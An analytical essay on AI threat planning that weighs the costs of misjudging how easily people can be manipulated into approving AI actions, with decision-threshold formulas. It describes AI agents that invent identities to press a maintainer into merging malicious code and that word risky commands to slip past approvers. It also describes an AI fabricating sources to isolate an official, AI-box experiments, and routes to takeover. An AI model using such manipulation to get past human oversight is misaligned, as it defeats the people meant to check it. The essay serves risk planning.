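# Overestimating and Underestimating Human Manipulability in AI Threat Planning: Comparing the Costs of the Two Errors

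## The two ways to misjudge how easily people are manipulated

Anyone who plans for threats from AI systems has to assume something about how easily those systems could manipulate people. Many safeguards depend on a person, such as an engineer who approves a command, an official who weighs a recommendation, or a voter who decides whether to believe a message. An underestimation error is planning as if these people were harder to manipulate than they are, which leaves the plan relying on a safeguard that will fail. An overestimation error is planning as if they were easier to manipulate than they are, which wastes money and sacrifices human judgement to prevent manipulation that people would have resisted unaided. Many writers have argued that one of these errors is common, but few have compared how much harm each one does.

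### One approval decision

A software team might give an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks by itself, running commands as it goes) access to the company's servers. The agent asks an engineer for approval before it does anything consequential. The team has to decide how much to rely on that approval. It could require nothing else, add an automated check before the engineer sees the request, ask for a second engineer on some requests, or forbid certain actions regardless of who approves them.

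If the team wrongly assumes that its engineers are hard to persuade, it will let a single approval cover requests such as deleting backups, and it won't add a second check because the existing one looks sound. An agent that describes risky actions in harmless terms then needs only one well-worded request. If the team instead wrongly assumes that its engineers are easy to persuade, it will take decisions away from them, block whole classes of action, and perhaps stop the agent from explaining its requests, for fear that the explanations might sway them. Work slows down, and the engineer who would have spotted a bad plan never sees it.

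Companies already face this choice. In August 2026, Anthropic stopped asking most users of its coding tool to approve each command and had an automated classifier do it instead. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that users were approving 97% of permission prompts. When a research vendor slipped one plainly dangerous command into the sessions of 1,053 paid testers, only 13.6% of them refused it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Keeping the testers as a second check behind the classifier would have raised the number of commands caught from 937 to 943.

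A company reported these figures about its own product, and the testers had none of their own code at risk. Human reviewers look better in other data. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) found in an exploratory analysis that people who reviewed an agent's actions as it worked approved 40% of those that overstepped the task and refused the rest. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People seem to review quite well when it is clear to them that they are making a decision.

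None of this measures manipulation, though, because nobody argued for the dangerous command, and the testers had probably stopped reading. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, similarly notes that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a wish to get on with the work. Fewer prompts would help with fatigue but would do nothing against a persuasive agent. Fatigue and manipulation can still occur together. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work at Google DeepMind on anticipated attacks designed to tire reviewers out or give them summaries that look benign.

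The classifier still leaves some decisions to the user. When it blocks an action, Claude may ask the user for permission, and after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the tool returns to manual approval. The requests that reach a person therefore come disproportionately from sessions in which the classifier has already refused something, which is where an agent's ability to persuade the user matters most.

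### The terms

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether fairly or unfairly. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement rather than by giving reasons they can inspect. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, where rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence holds up when the person examines it, while manipulation avoids that examination. Deception is manipulation that works by producing a false belief. Coercion is not a form of persuasion, because it forcibly limits the person's choices.

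Suppose the agent on the company's servers wants permission to open an outside connection. It persuades rationally if it shows the engineer the failing test and the missing file. It manipulates without deceiving if it saves the request for the end of a long run of routine ones, when it expects the engineer to approve by reflex. It deceives if it falsely claims that the security team has already agreed. It coerces if it threatens to publish the engineer's private messages.

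Researchers define "persuasion" differently. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) describes an ethics literature that treats persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion as distinct forms of influence, and some authors use "persuasion" only for rational influence. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, use the word broadly, partly because a person or model instructed to change someone's mind will usually mix fair and unfair methods. They also doubt that the two can be sharply separated, since an argument built from carefully selected true facts could count as either. Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" because it counts every change of mind, however the model caused it, so a model that convinces people with good evidence can score as well as one that tricks them.

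Intent is another point of dispute. *Artificial Influence* (2023), by Burtell and Woodside, defines AI persuasion without requiring intent. It cites Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who came to believe that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, although Google had no wish to convince him. A planner can mostly set aside the question of intent, since a wrongly granted approval does the same damage either way. But the planner does need to know whether the system's falsehoods follow incentives. Jones and Bergen use "strategic deception" for a system that can give true answers but selectively gives false ones when it has an incentive to. Spot checks work tolerably well against random errors, but much less well against a system that errs only where nobody is checking.

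Human manipulability is how likely particular people are to do a particular thing when an AI system tries to manipulate them into it. It matters a great deal in some threat scenarios and hardly at all in others.

In a manipulation scenario, the harm comes mainly through influence on human decisions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, described a small real instance in its *Incident Report*. During a cyber evaluation in July 2026, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press the project's maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no harm from this or the agents' other unsanctioned actions, but judged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

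In a hard-power scenario, the harm comes mainly through hacking, weapons, machines or other means that need no one's consent. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, describes such a case from the same month in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). An autonomous system of AI agents broke into part of the company and reached internal data and several credentials without needing anyone there to agree to anything.

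As a rough test, a scenario counts as manipulation if the harm would not have happened had every person involved said no. The attack on the software project counts, even though the aim was to plant malicious code, because it fails without the maintainer's approval. Blackmail is coercion rather than manipulation, but it belongs in the same category because it still needs somebody to give in.

### What each error loses

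| | Planner assumes people are hard to manipulate | Planner assumes people are easy to manipulate |
|---|---|---|
| **People are in fact easy to manipulate** | Underestimation error. The planner loses whatever the human decision was protecting, along with the other barriers that nobody built because the human one looked sufficient. | The plan fits. Safeguards cost money and time, and they prevent losses. |
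| **People are in fact hard to manipulate** | The plan fits. People refuse bad requests, and the planner spends little on extra safeguards. | Overestimation error. The planner loses the price of the safeguards, the human judgement and trust that they displace, and the effort that could have gone to hard-power scenarios. |

The planner loses something even in the cells where the plan fits. Safeguards have downsides when people need them, and a few people will still give way in a population that mostly resists. The added loss from an error is therefore the difference between the two cells in the same row, or what the planner lost minus what the planner would have lost with the right assumption. Once both differences are estimated in the same units, the planner can calculate a break-even probability, which is the chance of high manipulability above which a safeguard is worth using.

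Overestimating how easily people are manipulated can waste money on unneeded safeguards, and those safeguards can also do harm. For example, a rule against persuasive AI would give up its good uses. University of Bath's *Can AI persuade us?* points to emerging evidence that conversations with AI systems can reduce belief in conspiracy theories, sometimes lastingly. This kind of harm is also hard to see, because a successful manipulation may come to light as an incident, but if a safeguard keeps an engineer out of a decision, no one files a report about the bad plan the engineer would have rejected.

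A two-by-two table is a simplification. Manipulability is a matter of degree, and the same engineer may completely resist one request but be easily talked into another.

### Where the question came from

The question long predates current AI systems. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, was arguing with people who wanted to keep an advanced AI on sealed hardware, able to communicate only by text with its programmers. He answered that it would convince them to let it out: "Humans are not secure." When they said that no words could move them, he offered to play the AI himself in a private chat of at least two hours, and to pay them if he failed. He staked $10 against his first opponent and $20 against the second, and both let him out. In a 2008 essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he reported playing three more games for higher stakes, winning one and losing two.

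Yudkowsky himself called the results of his AI-box experiments anecdotal. His rules forbade both players from revealing what they said to each other, and a gatekeeper who gave in released nothing dangerous. Three releases in five games count against the claim that a determined person can always say no, but they can't support an estimate of how often people would refuse.

In 2020 and 2021 the discussion moved to online forums and widened from a single gatekeeper to chatbots in everyday life and tailored propaganda. In the 2021 essay *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes doubted that a short encounter with an untrusted party could do much, since evolution should have left people with few easily exploited weaknesses. Barnes worried more about an assistant that is right every day on matters its user can check, so that the user believes it on matters they can't. Barnes gave a 30% chance that such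 an assistant would be technically possible at least a year before AI capable of long-range strategic planning, and called the essay's figures "very made-up numbers".

From about 2024, measurement became the main source of evidence. At the end of that year, Jones and Bergen called it unclear whether language models persuade much better than people do. In June 2026, Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, summarised four experiments, totalling 18,978 conversations, in which AI systems out-persuaded human experts in text. Akbulut and colleagues, working with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, found effects that differed by subject area and country. The newer work has the large samples and control conditions that Yudkowsky's games lacked. But its participants were giving opinions or committing modest sums of money, not guarding anything, so it addresses a different question.

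### Which error planners are said to make

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an early 2026 essay, argues that planners underestimate the danger. Users have good reason to trust an AI adviser that is nearly always right, so they have little reason to check the rare claim that is false. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* adds that modest persuasive skill would be enough if an AI used it on the right person, such as the head of an AI company.

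The opposite view is that planners overestimate how easily people are manipulated. Advertisers, campaigners and governments have refined persuasion for generations, and Jones and Bergen describe the possibility that language models add very little, because their messages are no more persuasive than the best human ones or because rival groups' uses of them cancel out. Barnes worried about trusted assistants but thought concern about persuasion was "likely to get overblown" and put the threat at perhaps a tenth the size of more standard alignment failures, in which an AI seeks power against its makers' wishes.

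*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* (2026) reports that most players in its author's tabletop exercises about rapid AI progress rate the AI systems as less persuasive than the author thinks they would be. The exercises have no correct answer to score players by, so this is the author's judgement against theirs. A commenter offered a better test, pointing out that politicians have always had biased technical advisers and democracies have survived them. The author replied that those politicians still did most of the thinking about whether to believe the advice, and that AI systems will take over much of that thinking too. The commenter largely accepted this for very capable systems, but wanted to call the problem deference rather than persuasion.

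Whether the person deciding can check a claim without relying on the AI seems to matter more than the label. An engineer who can read the log can do this, but a minister who gets the briefing, the summary of objections and the list of alternatives from a single system may not be able to.

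## Stating whose manipulability a plan depends on

The claim that "humans are easy to manipulate" is too vague to be true or false. Akbulut and colleagues got results from a single model that would support both that claim and its opposite. In their public policy experiments, people who talked with the model were more likely than people who read information cards to change their opinions and to agree to sign a petition, but not significantly more likely to give money. In the health experiments, when the researchers gave the model a hidden goal without telling it to use manipulative tactics, it did worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences. Results in India also differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

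### Five blanks

A usable assumption fills in five blanks: whom the AI system targets, through what channel, for how long, to get them to do what, and against what counter-influence, which means anything that pushes the other way, such as a rival's message or a colleague's doubts. As one question:

> If an AI system works on ___ through ___ for ___, while ___ pushes the other way, how likely are they to ___?

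The answer is the planner's estimate of manipulability. Here are four illustrations:

| Who | Channel | How long | To do what | Counter-influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters who support the leading candidate | Chatbot conversations | Ten minutes each | Vote for the rival | The leader's campaign, the news, friends |
| An official with an AI adviser | The AI's briefings, and staff papers that rely on the same AI | A month | Stop trusting a longtime human adviser | The human adviser's own defence |
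| The maintainer of a public software project | Proposed code, and comments from invented accounts | A few days | Approve malicious code | Other contributors, a test on an isolated machine |
| An overseer who approves an agent's commands | The agent's requests and explanations | One working day | Approve the deletion of backups | An automated check, the log, a second engineer |

When a plan depends on voters' manipulability, planners are most likely to forget to specify counter-influence. Akbulut and colleagues forbade participants to leave the browser window because the non-profits in the study were made up and a quick search would have revealed this. Nobody in the study argued the other side, whereas many people in an election have the job of doing so.

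*my brush with superhuman persuasion* describes what happened when two sides tried to persuade the same person. Its author opened a question on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, promised to try very hard to settle it as "no", and invited users to talk them into "yes". The harder one side pushed, the harder the other pushed back, and the author concluded that persuasion is "thermostatic". A commenter objected that peer pressure works the other way, because each person who joins in makes the next more likely to. Both patterns are common, so a planner needs a reason to expect one or the other in a given case and shouldn't assume that rival messages cancel out.

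The maintainer's row is based on the attack that AISI reported, which shows why duration needs its own blank. The agent researched the project's maintainers before it approached them. When someone challenged its code in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered coming back under a new identity. Suppose a maintainer has a 2% chance of giving way to any one attempt. If the attempts were independent, at least one of 35 would more likely than not succeed. A maintainer who has caught one bad submission will probably look harder at the next, so the true chance over 35 attempts should be lower. A 2% estimate is therefore of little use unless the planner says whether it covers one message or a whole campaign.

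The act being requested matters at least as much. As *my brush with superhuman persuasion* points out, getting someone to give up confidential information is probably much harder than getting them to scroll for a few more seconds, and much easier than getting them to betray their family. An overseer who approves a harmless-looking file transfer fifty times a day hasn't shown how they would respond to a request to delete the backups.

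### How many people have to yield

The template describes one person, but the plan may fail if any one of many people gives in to manipulation, or only if several do so together, and the risk of failure is very different in these two cases.

Suppose that 100 people can each approve a change alone, and each has a 2% chance of yielding. The chance that all of them refuse is 0.98 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 13%. So the chance that at least one yields is

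1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%.

Now suppose that two named people must both approve, and that they decide independently. The chance that both yield is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. The people in both examples are equally hard to manipulate, yet the first plan is over 2,000 times as likely to fail. A planner who concludes that the first plan is safe because 98% of people refuse has made an underestimation error, even though the estimate for each person is correct.

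The average also doesn't show who is likely to yield. If 96 of the 100 would never yield and the other four would each yield half the time, the average is still 2%, but the chance that at least one yields rises to about 94%. An attacker who could identify those four would only have to approach them.

A plan to sway an election depends on the share of voters who yield, so neither calculation fits it. One very gullible person might matter as a maintainer but doesn't as a voter. If an AI system talked to a million supporters of the leading candidate and 2% of them switched to the rival, the lead would shrink by 40,000 votes. That would overturn a close election but not a landslide.

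### When everyone relies on the same source

The 0.04% figure depends on the two people deciding independently, which they don't do if they get their information from the same place. The chance that both yield is the chance that the first yields multiplied by the chance that the second yields given that the first has. If the second person has a separate source of information, the second chance may stay near 2%. If both read the same misleading summary, it could be 50%, which makes the joint chance 1%. If whatever convinces one is certain to convince the other, the joint chance is 2%, the same as with only one approver.

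*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes how this could happen to the official in the table. Over a month, an AI leads a politician to believe that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining them. The politician seems to have half a dozen sources, but the AI is behind all of them. The chief of staff mentions that the adviser has hardly been at work lately. The AI fabricates a think tank report that the adviser's foreign policy advice has been consistently bad. Constituents' letters, some of them synthetic, demand what the adviser told the politician to ignore. When the politician asks for the evidence on the other side, the AI supplies the weakest counterarguments it can find.

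The essay suggests preventing copies of an AI from coordinating, for instance by avoiding large memory banks shared across a government. It also suggests using AI systems with conflicting goals to catch each other's lies, though it cautions that one system may not always have the motive or opportunity to expose the other. Buying the second reviewer's AI from a different company helps only partly if both systems summarise the same fabricated report. Somebody has to check the facts another way, perhaps by phoning the think tank or talking to the adviser.

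Shared information has the opposite effect when a plan needs only one person to yield. If the 100 people who can approve a change always yield or refuse together, the chance that at least one yields falls from 87% to 2%. But when one does, all 100 do, which would be much worse in a legislature than in a software project.

### An AI only slightly better than people

The arithmetic helps explain why some writers think a small advantage in persuasion would be dangerous. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* starts from the fact that some humans have taken over countries. An AI seeking power could therefore find ambitious people, help them, and put more effort into those who made progress. Most would fail, as most ambitious people do, but the AI could tolerate those failures if it helped enough people.

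A quicker route is to persuade one person, the head of an AI company. The essay's author expects this person to be more susceptible than most, because optimism about AI drew them to the job and they are inclined to think well of what they built. Such a company's models write code that runs almost everywhere and talk to almost a billion people, so someone who controlled the company could use it to spread spyware or influence its users. Persuading a single leader could therefore be worth more than persuading a great many voters.

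The essay's main objection comes from a friend of the author, who held that power has something like an efficient market. When someone gains influence by a new trick, people notice, adapt and push back. The author replies that revolutions are common and some dictators have kept power for life, so the market fails often enough for a patient AI to wait for its chance. But backing many candidates works best if each failure leaves the next attempt as easy as the last, and failures tend to put people on guard. For example, AISI shut down all its evaluation runs within an hour of the first alert and is now tightening its controls on internet access. Attackers can also learn from failures. Later agents in the same evaluation found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

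A different objection in *levels of superpersuasion* is that intelligence can't make up for a narrow channel. A superhuman chess program that can use only half its pieces will lose to a mediocre player. Much human persuasion works by giving people what they want, and an AI confined to a chat window by default has no money, status or company to offer. Charisma also depends heavily on circumstances. Rasputin had great influence over the Russian imperial couple largely because they believed he could heal their son, and other people at court saw the danger and murdered him.

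These points count more against an AI that can persuade anyone than against one that can look for the right person at the right moment. *levels of superpersuasion* itself grants that an AI could gain a hold over people by being a very good adviser. Its author would be surprised if an AI went beyond matching the persuasiveness of history's most charismatic leaders and tailoring its approach to a great many people at once. The argument in *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* requires no stronger ability than that.

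A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggested that persuasion might be unusually hard for AI to master, since evolution rewarded people for being good at persuasion but not at mathematics. The same commenter then doubted this because language models already argue fairly well, and the experiments that Clark summarised give further reason to doubt it for text conversations. Another commenter asked what an AI would do with its power if it still needed people to run everything. The reply was that it would convince everyone that AI was safe, speed up the deployment of robots, and take over once the robots could replace people. On that account, the plan is a manipulation scenario until the robots arrive and a hard-power scenario afterwards.

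The argument gives good reason to think that "only slightly better than people" isn't reassuring when one person controls a great deal. It doesn't show how likely any particular leader is to yield, so a planner who accepts it still has to fill in the five blanks for that leader, including who could overrule them.

### Bribery, blackmail and impersonation

The Manifold author initially thought there was about an 80% chance of resolving the question "no", but resolved it "yes" after a month. By then, users had pledged about $4,000 to charity, and one of them had written every day, met the author in person, and explained that he had a side bet with his son. One reader concluded that bribery and blackmail are the most effective forms of persuasion. Another said that the experiment had mostly measured the author's price. The author wondered whether the AI or the money would deserve the credit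 if someone gave an AI $10,000 to spend on bribes.

An honest bribe isn't manipulation, because the person knows what is on offer and can weigh it. If the AI has no money and never intends to pay, the offer is a deception. Impersonation is a clearer case of manipulation, since it works by making someone believe something false about who is talking to them.

Blackmail is coercion, but milder pressure is harder to classify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last revised 2026) gives "emotional blackmail", such as threatening to sulk or end a friendship, as an example of manipulation. The entry describes theories that treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure. *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020) argues that the trickery and pressure accounts each fit only some of the clear cases. Nagging, for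 example, usually isn't hidden from its target.

The plan has to cover impersonation, bribery, bad arguments and blackmail, and telling them apart matters mainly because they need different defences. Checking identities stops an impostor but not a bribe, and training people to spot bad arguments doesn't protect them from blackmail by an AI that has found their secrets.

People who disagree about "superpersuasion" often mean different things by the word. One person imagines an AI that can talk anyone into anything, which seems absurd. Another imagines an AI that also bribes, threatens and lies, which is much easier to believe. They could argue about whether superpersuasion is possible while agreeing about what would happen in every actual case. Definitions vary just as much in the level of skill they require. Clark uses the word for a measured lead over expert human persuaders. *my brush with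 superhuman persuasion* reserves superhuman persuasion for something like getting people to do what they have firmly decided not to do, and the highest level in *levels of superpersuasion* is a noise that makes a listener's arm move an inch to the left. An AI could already meet Clark's definition and never reach that highest level.

### Signs of a badly stated assumption

A vague claim about manipulability is easiest to spot when it names no act. Nobody can check "our staff are resistant to manipulation", but they can check "an engineer who sees only the agent's own summary will refuse to delete the backups at least 95% of the time". Claims about "the public" or "a human in the loop" are usually vague too, because they don't identify who decides or how many people have to yield.

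Planners should also be suspicious when the evidence covers different people or conditions from those the plan assumes. A study of ten-minute conversations about policy can't by itself support a claim about an official who has worked with an AI adviser for a year. Similarly, one maintainer's refusal of one piece of code from AISI's agent is little evidence of how a hundred other maintainers would respond.

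Some assumptions give one side all the advantages. A plan tends to overestimate manipulability if it allows the AI a month, several invented identities and detailed knowledge of its target, while assuming the target's colleagues notice nothing. Counting two approvals as independent when both people read the same AI's summary tends to produce an underestimate. A planner who excludes bribery from the definition of manipulation must cover it elsewhere in the plan, or the team will have protected the maintainer against arguments but not bribes.

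## Turning the two losses into a decision threshold

A planner who has filled in the five blanks will seldom know the answer to the resulting question. They may think an overseer is fairly unlikely to let an agent delete the backups and still be unsure whether to add a second check. That decision depends on how the loss from a needless check compares with the loss from a missing one. A little algebra turns this comparison into a threshold probability.

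### The break-even probability

Take one safeguard and one group of people, and suppose for now that the people are either easy to manipulate or robust, meaning hard to manipulate. Five quantities matter:

- p is the probability that these people are easy to manipulate.
- L is the loss to expect if they are and the planner does nothing.
- r is the share of L that the safeguard averts.
- C is the safeguard's price, which the planner pays either way.
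- S is its side harm, the damage it does if the people turn out to be robust.

Without the safeguard, the expected loss is pL. With it, the planner pays C for certain, still loses (1 − r)L if the people are easy to manipulate, and suffers S if they are robust. The expected loss is then

C + p(1 − r)L + (1 − p)S.

The safeguard pays when this is less than pL. Subtracting p(1 − r)L from both sides leaves C + (1 − p)S < prL, and collecting the terms in p gives

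p > (C + S) / (rL + S).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. As an illustration with invented figures, let L = 100, r = 0.5 and C = 2:

| Side harm (S) | Calculation | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 / 50 | 4% |
| 4 | 6 / 54 | 11% |
| 40 | 42 / 90 | 47% |

With a side harm of 40, the safeguard is worth having only if the people are at least about as likely as not to be easy to manipulate, even though the loss is 100 and the price is only 2 in every row. A side harm that large is plausible. If the safeguard takes decisions away from engineers, S includes the harm from every bad plan they would have caught, and some of those plans could do as much damage as the manipulation would. Higher stakes barely lower the break-even probability if they raise L and S in proportion. With L = 1,000 and S = 400, it is still about 45%.

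Doctors use the same reasoning to decide whether to treat a patient who may not be ill. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out the classic rule, which is to treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1 / (1 + B/H). B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. For the planner, B is rL − C, the added loss from an underestimation error, and H is C + S, the added loss from an overestimation error. Substituting these gives the formula above. In the last row of the table, B is 48 and H is 42.

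The decision threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses. *The Subtleties of Error Management* (McKay and Efferson, 2010) shows that the confidence someone needs before acting falls steeply as the losses first become unequal, then levels off. The break-even probability is 50% when the losses are equal, 10% when the ratio is 9 to 1, and 1% when it is 99 to 1. Whether the loss from underestimating is 50 or 100 times as large as the loss from overestimating will therefore rarely change a decision, but whether it is equally large or three times as large often will.

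### Choosing the numbers

Most mistakes with the formula come from putting a loss in the wrong place. L must account for the chance that no AI system ever tries anything. If losing the backups would be a loss of 1,000 and there is a 10% chance that the agent would try to get them deleted, L is 100. Lowering p as well because an attempt is unlikely would count that chance twice, since p is only about the people. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn of similar double counting in medicine. If doctors define a disease by the event the treatment is meant to prevent, such as a new blood clot, the risk of that event enters both the probability and the outcomes.

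The share averted, r, measures only what this safeguard adds to existing ones. In Anthropic's test, for example, the human testers would have caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed, so their r as a second check was about 5%. If r were 5% in the middle row of the table, the break-even probability would rise from 11% to 67%.

S covers only harm that depends on people being robust, so any harm the safeguard does regardless belongs in C. For example, a rule against persuasive AI blocks its good uses even if people are easy to manipulate. Moving the 40 from S to C raises the break-even probability from 47% to 84%. C should also include whatever good the same money would have done against hard-power scenarios.

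The planner also has to decide whose losses count. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight to their formula for patients who mind the harms of treatment more, or less, than the harms of the disease. A company that ignores side harm to its users would use the 4% in the first row even if the true side harm were 40. A company that ignores its customers' losses would make the opposite mistake, because its L would be too small.

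### Testing before deciding

Planners can often investigate before they commit. Pauker and Kassirer, in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), derived two thresholds for doctors who can order a test. Doctors should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, test between the two, and treat straight away above the upper one.

A company could test its engineers with a drill in which a colleague tries to talk them into approving harmful requests. Suppose the drill is always accurate but adds a loss of 5, and the side harm is 40. If the planner would otherwise do nothing, the drill reduces the loss by 48 whenever it shows that the engineers are easy to manipulate, so it is worth running if p is above 5/48, or about 10%. If the planner would otherwise install the safeguard, the drill reduces the loss by 42 whenever it shows that the engineers are robust, so it is worth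 running if p is below 1 − 5/42, or about 88%. Running the drill is therefore the best choice when p is between about 10% and 88%.

If the safeguard causes no side harm, the same drill is never worth running. Installing the safeguard needlessly loses only 2, so a planner who thinks p is above 4% should install it without the drill. The more human judgement a safeguard displaces, the more valuable it is to learn whether people need it. A real drill will sometimes produce the wrong result, which narrows the range in which it is worth running. These calculations also leave out option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

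### When manipulability is a matter of degree

Many safeguards come in amounts. Suppose that a team has to decide how many wrongly approved deletions a month it should be ready to reverse. It thinks that the true number is as likely to be above 5 as below, and that there is a 90% chance that it will be 20 or fewer. Every deletion beyond what the team prepared for costs nine hours of work, and every preparation it turns out not to need costs one hour. (These figures are again invented.)

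Preparing for one more deletion saves nine hours if the true number is above the current level and wastes one hour if it isn't. The team should therefore keep adding until the chance of needing more has fallen to one in ten, which means preparing for 20 deletions.

In general, if each unit of underestimation causes a loss of a and each unit of overestimation causes a loss of b, the best level to plan for is the a/(a + b) quantile of the estimate. The true value has an a/(a + b) chance of being at or below this level. At a ratio of 9 to 1 it is the 90th percentile, and with equal losses it is the median, or 5 deletions in the example. Side harm from unneeded preparations lowers the level. If each one did another three hours' worth of damage, the ratio would be 9 to 4 and the team should plan for about the 69th percentile.

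Forecasters have long used this rule. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) traces it to Koenker and Bassett's 1978 work and mentions electricity grid operators, who must decide how much reserve to hold. *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (2018) gives the same rule for sales forecasts, where running out of stock and overstocking seldom cost the same.

The rule assumes that each additional unit adds as much loss as the last. If one particular deletion would destroy the company's only copy of its data, the loss jumps at that point, and the break-even formula suits the decision better. Extreme loss ratios are also hard to use, because a planner with a ratio of 99 to 1 needs to know the 99th percentile, and estimates usually have the least evidence at the top of their range.

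### False alarms and misses

Both rules belong to a tradition that includes signal detection theory, the study of how to tell a real signal from noise. A detector can raise a false alarm, which corresponds to an overestimation error, or miss a real signal, which corresponds to an underestimation error. Making the detector less sensitive reduces false alarms but increases misses. Haselton and Buss (2000), in *Error Management Theory*, credit Green and Swets (1966) with the principle that engineers should bias a system towards its less harmful error. Designers of fire alarms accept false alarms to avoid missing a fire, while scientists usually accept missed discoveries to avoid announcing false ones. Either bias can increase the number of errors while reducing the total harm they do.

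A planner who makes the right decision every time, given what they know, can therefore still have a record that looks terrible. Suppose they adopt a series of safeguards for which p is just above a break-even probability of 11%. In nearly nine cases out of ten, the people will turn out to have been robust, and the planner will have made an overestimation error.

Haselton and Buss applied the idea to evolution in their error management theory, which holds that natural selection biased human judgement towards whichever error did our ancestors less harm. They predicted that women would underestimate men's willingness to commit to a relationship, because wrongly trusting a man used to do more harm than wrongly doubting him. Among 217 undergraduates, women rated men's avoidance of commitment at 4.52 on a seven-point scale, while men rated it at 3.96. The theory also predicts that men will overestimate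 women's sexual interest, because missing an opportunity was supposedly the more harmful mistake for men. *The Paranoid Optimist* (Haselton and Nettle, 2006) extends the theory to many other biases, including people's estimates of when an approaching object will reach them. The direction of the bias depends on which error does more harm, so the theory doesn't support caution in general.

The best-known version favours caution. In *The smoke detector principle*, Nesse (2018) describes an animal that hears a noise that might be a lion. Fleeing uses 100 calories and gives complete protection, while an attack does harm equivalent to 10,000 calories, so the animal should flee if the chance of a lion is above 1%. Nesse adds that 99% of responses will then be false alarms, but this is true only of noises at the threshold. When the chance of a lion is 30%, 70% of flights will be false alarms.

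With r = 1 and S = 0, the break-even formula reduces to C/L, which is Nesse's rule. He presents it as a special case for when the response is a small burden and the potential loss is large, so planners who use the smoke detector analogy should check that their case fits. A false alarm from a smoke detector wastes a minute or two, whereas a rule that takes engineers out of decisions means losing their judgement every working day. Nesse also points out that better information allows fewer false alarms with no loss of safety, which is another reason to run the drill.

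### What to do and what to believe

Unequal losses from the two errors should change what a planner does, but they aren't evidence about how easily people are manipulated. Gneiting (2009) illustrates this distinction in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* with a simulation of a volatile asset price. One forecaster knew the process that generated the price and always gave its true expected value. Another gave the same very low number every day, and still scored slightly better on the average size of the errors. Under that measure, the best forecast was 0.455 times the expected value, and under a different measure it was 2.366 times. A forecaster with a single set of beliefs should therefore give forecasts that differ by a factor of about five, depending on how errors are penalized.

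A planner who adjusts the probability estimate instead will count the losses twice. Suppose the best estimate is p = 10% and the safeguard has a side harm of 40. Someone raises the estimate to 50% "to be on the safe side" and installs the safeguard because 50% is above the break-even probability of 47%. At 10%, installing it raises the expected loss from 10 to 43. The inflated estimate also affects other decisions. At 10%, a safeguard with no side harm is justified and one with a side harm of 40 is not, but a planner who had written down 50% would install both.

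McKay and Efferson argue that supporters of error management theory often treat biased behaviour as a sign of biased belief, when expected-utility reasoning from accurate beliefs would produce the same behaviour. In their example, a man needs only a 1% chance of success to make approaching a woman worthwhile, and he knows that 2% of women would welcome it. He approaches everyone and gets turned down 98% of the time, although his beliefs are accurate. Likewise, a company may require two approvals for every change because its planners think engineers are gullible, or because they think engineers are reliable but the data is irreplaceable. To show that planners overestimate manipulability, a critic therefore needs to know their estimates as well as their safeguards.

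McKay and Efferson allow an exception when something prevents a creature from forming accurate beliefs. Beliefs that err in the safer direction may then be the next best thing. An organisation could reasonably tell busy staff to treat every unexpected request as an attempt at manipulation, since they can't work out a probability each time. But whoever writes that instruction still needs an unbiased estimate of the probability to judge whether the instruction does more good than harm.

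### Precaution on both sides

"Better safe than sorry" assumes that the planner knows which choice is safe. The strong form of the precautionary principle demands regulation whenever an activity might endanger health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost high. Sunstein (2003) objects in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that this forbids every option, including doing nothing. Slow drug approval protects patients from bad medicines but denies them good ones. A ban on nuclear power may lead countries to burn more coal. The head of the US Environmental Protection Agency said that the cost of removing arsenic had forced some water companies to close, leaving their customers to dig wells with even worse water.

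Safeguards against manipulation create similar risks. Stopping an agent from explaining its requests also removes explanations that might have exposed a bad plan. If a team replaces its engineer with a classifier, an attacker can try to defeat the software instead of persuading a person, which turns a manipulation scenario into a hard-power one.

The formula includes these risks, so Sunstein's objection doesn't count against it the way it does against a blanket rule, but planners still have to look for them. Sunstein thinks that people mind losing what they have more than missing out on a benefit, and that they tend to focus on one vivid problem and overlook the side effects of solving it. If he is right, many planners will leave S at zero without noticing. People can also neglect the danger itself, and Sunstein cites case studies in which governments reacted too slowly to real dangers such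 as asbestos.

He accepts weaker versions of the principle and suggests matching the response to the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify telling the public, and even stronger evidence might justify regulation. The break-even formula supports that ordering, since research and disclosure usually cost little and do little side harm, so they are worth doing even when the probability of harm is low.

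### Tiny chances of vast losses

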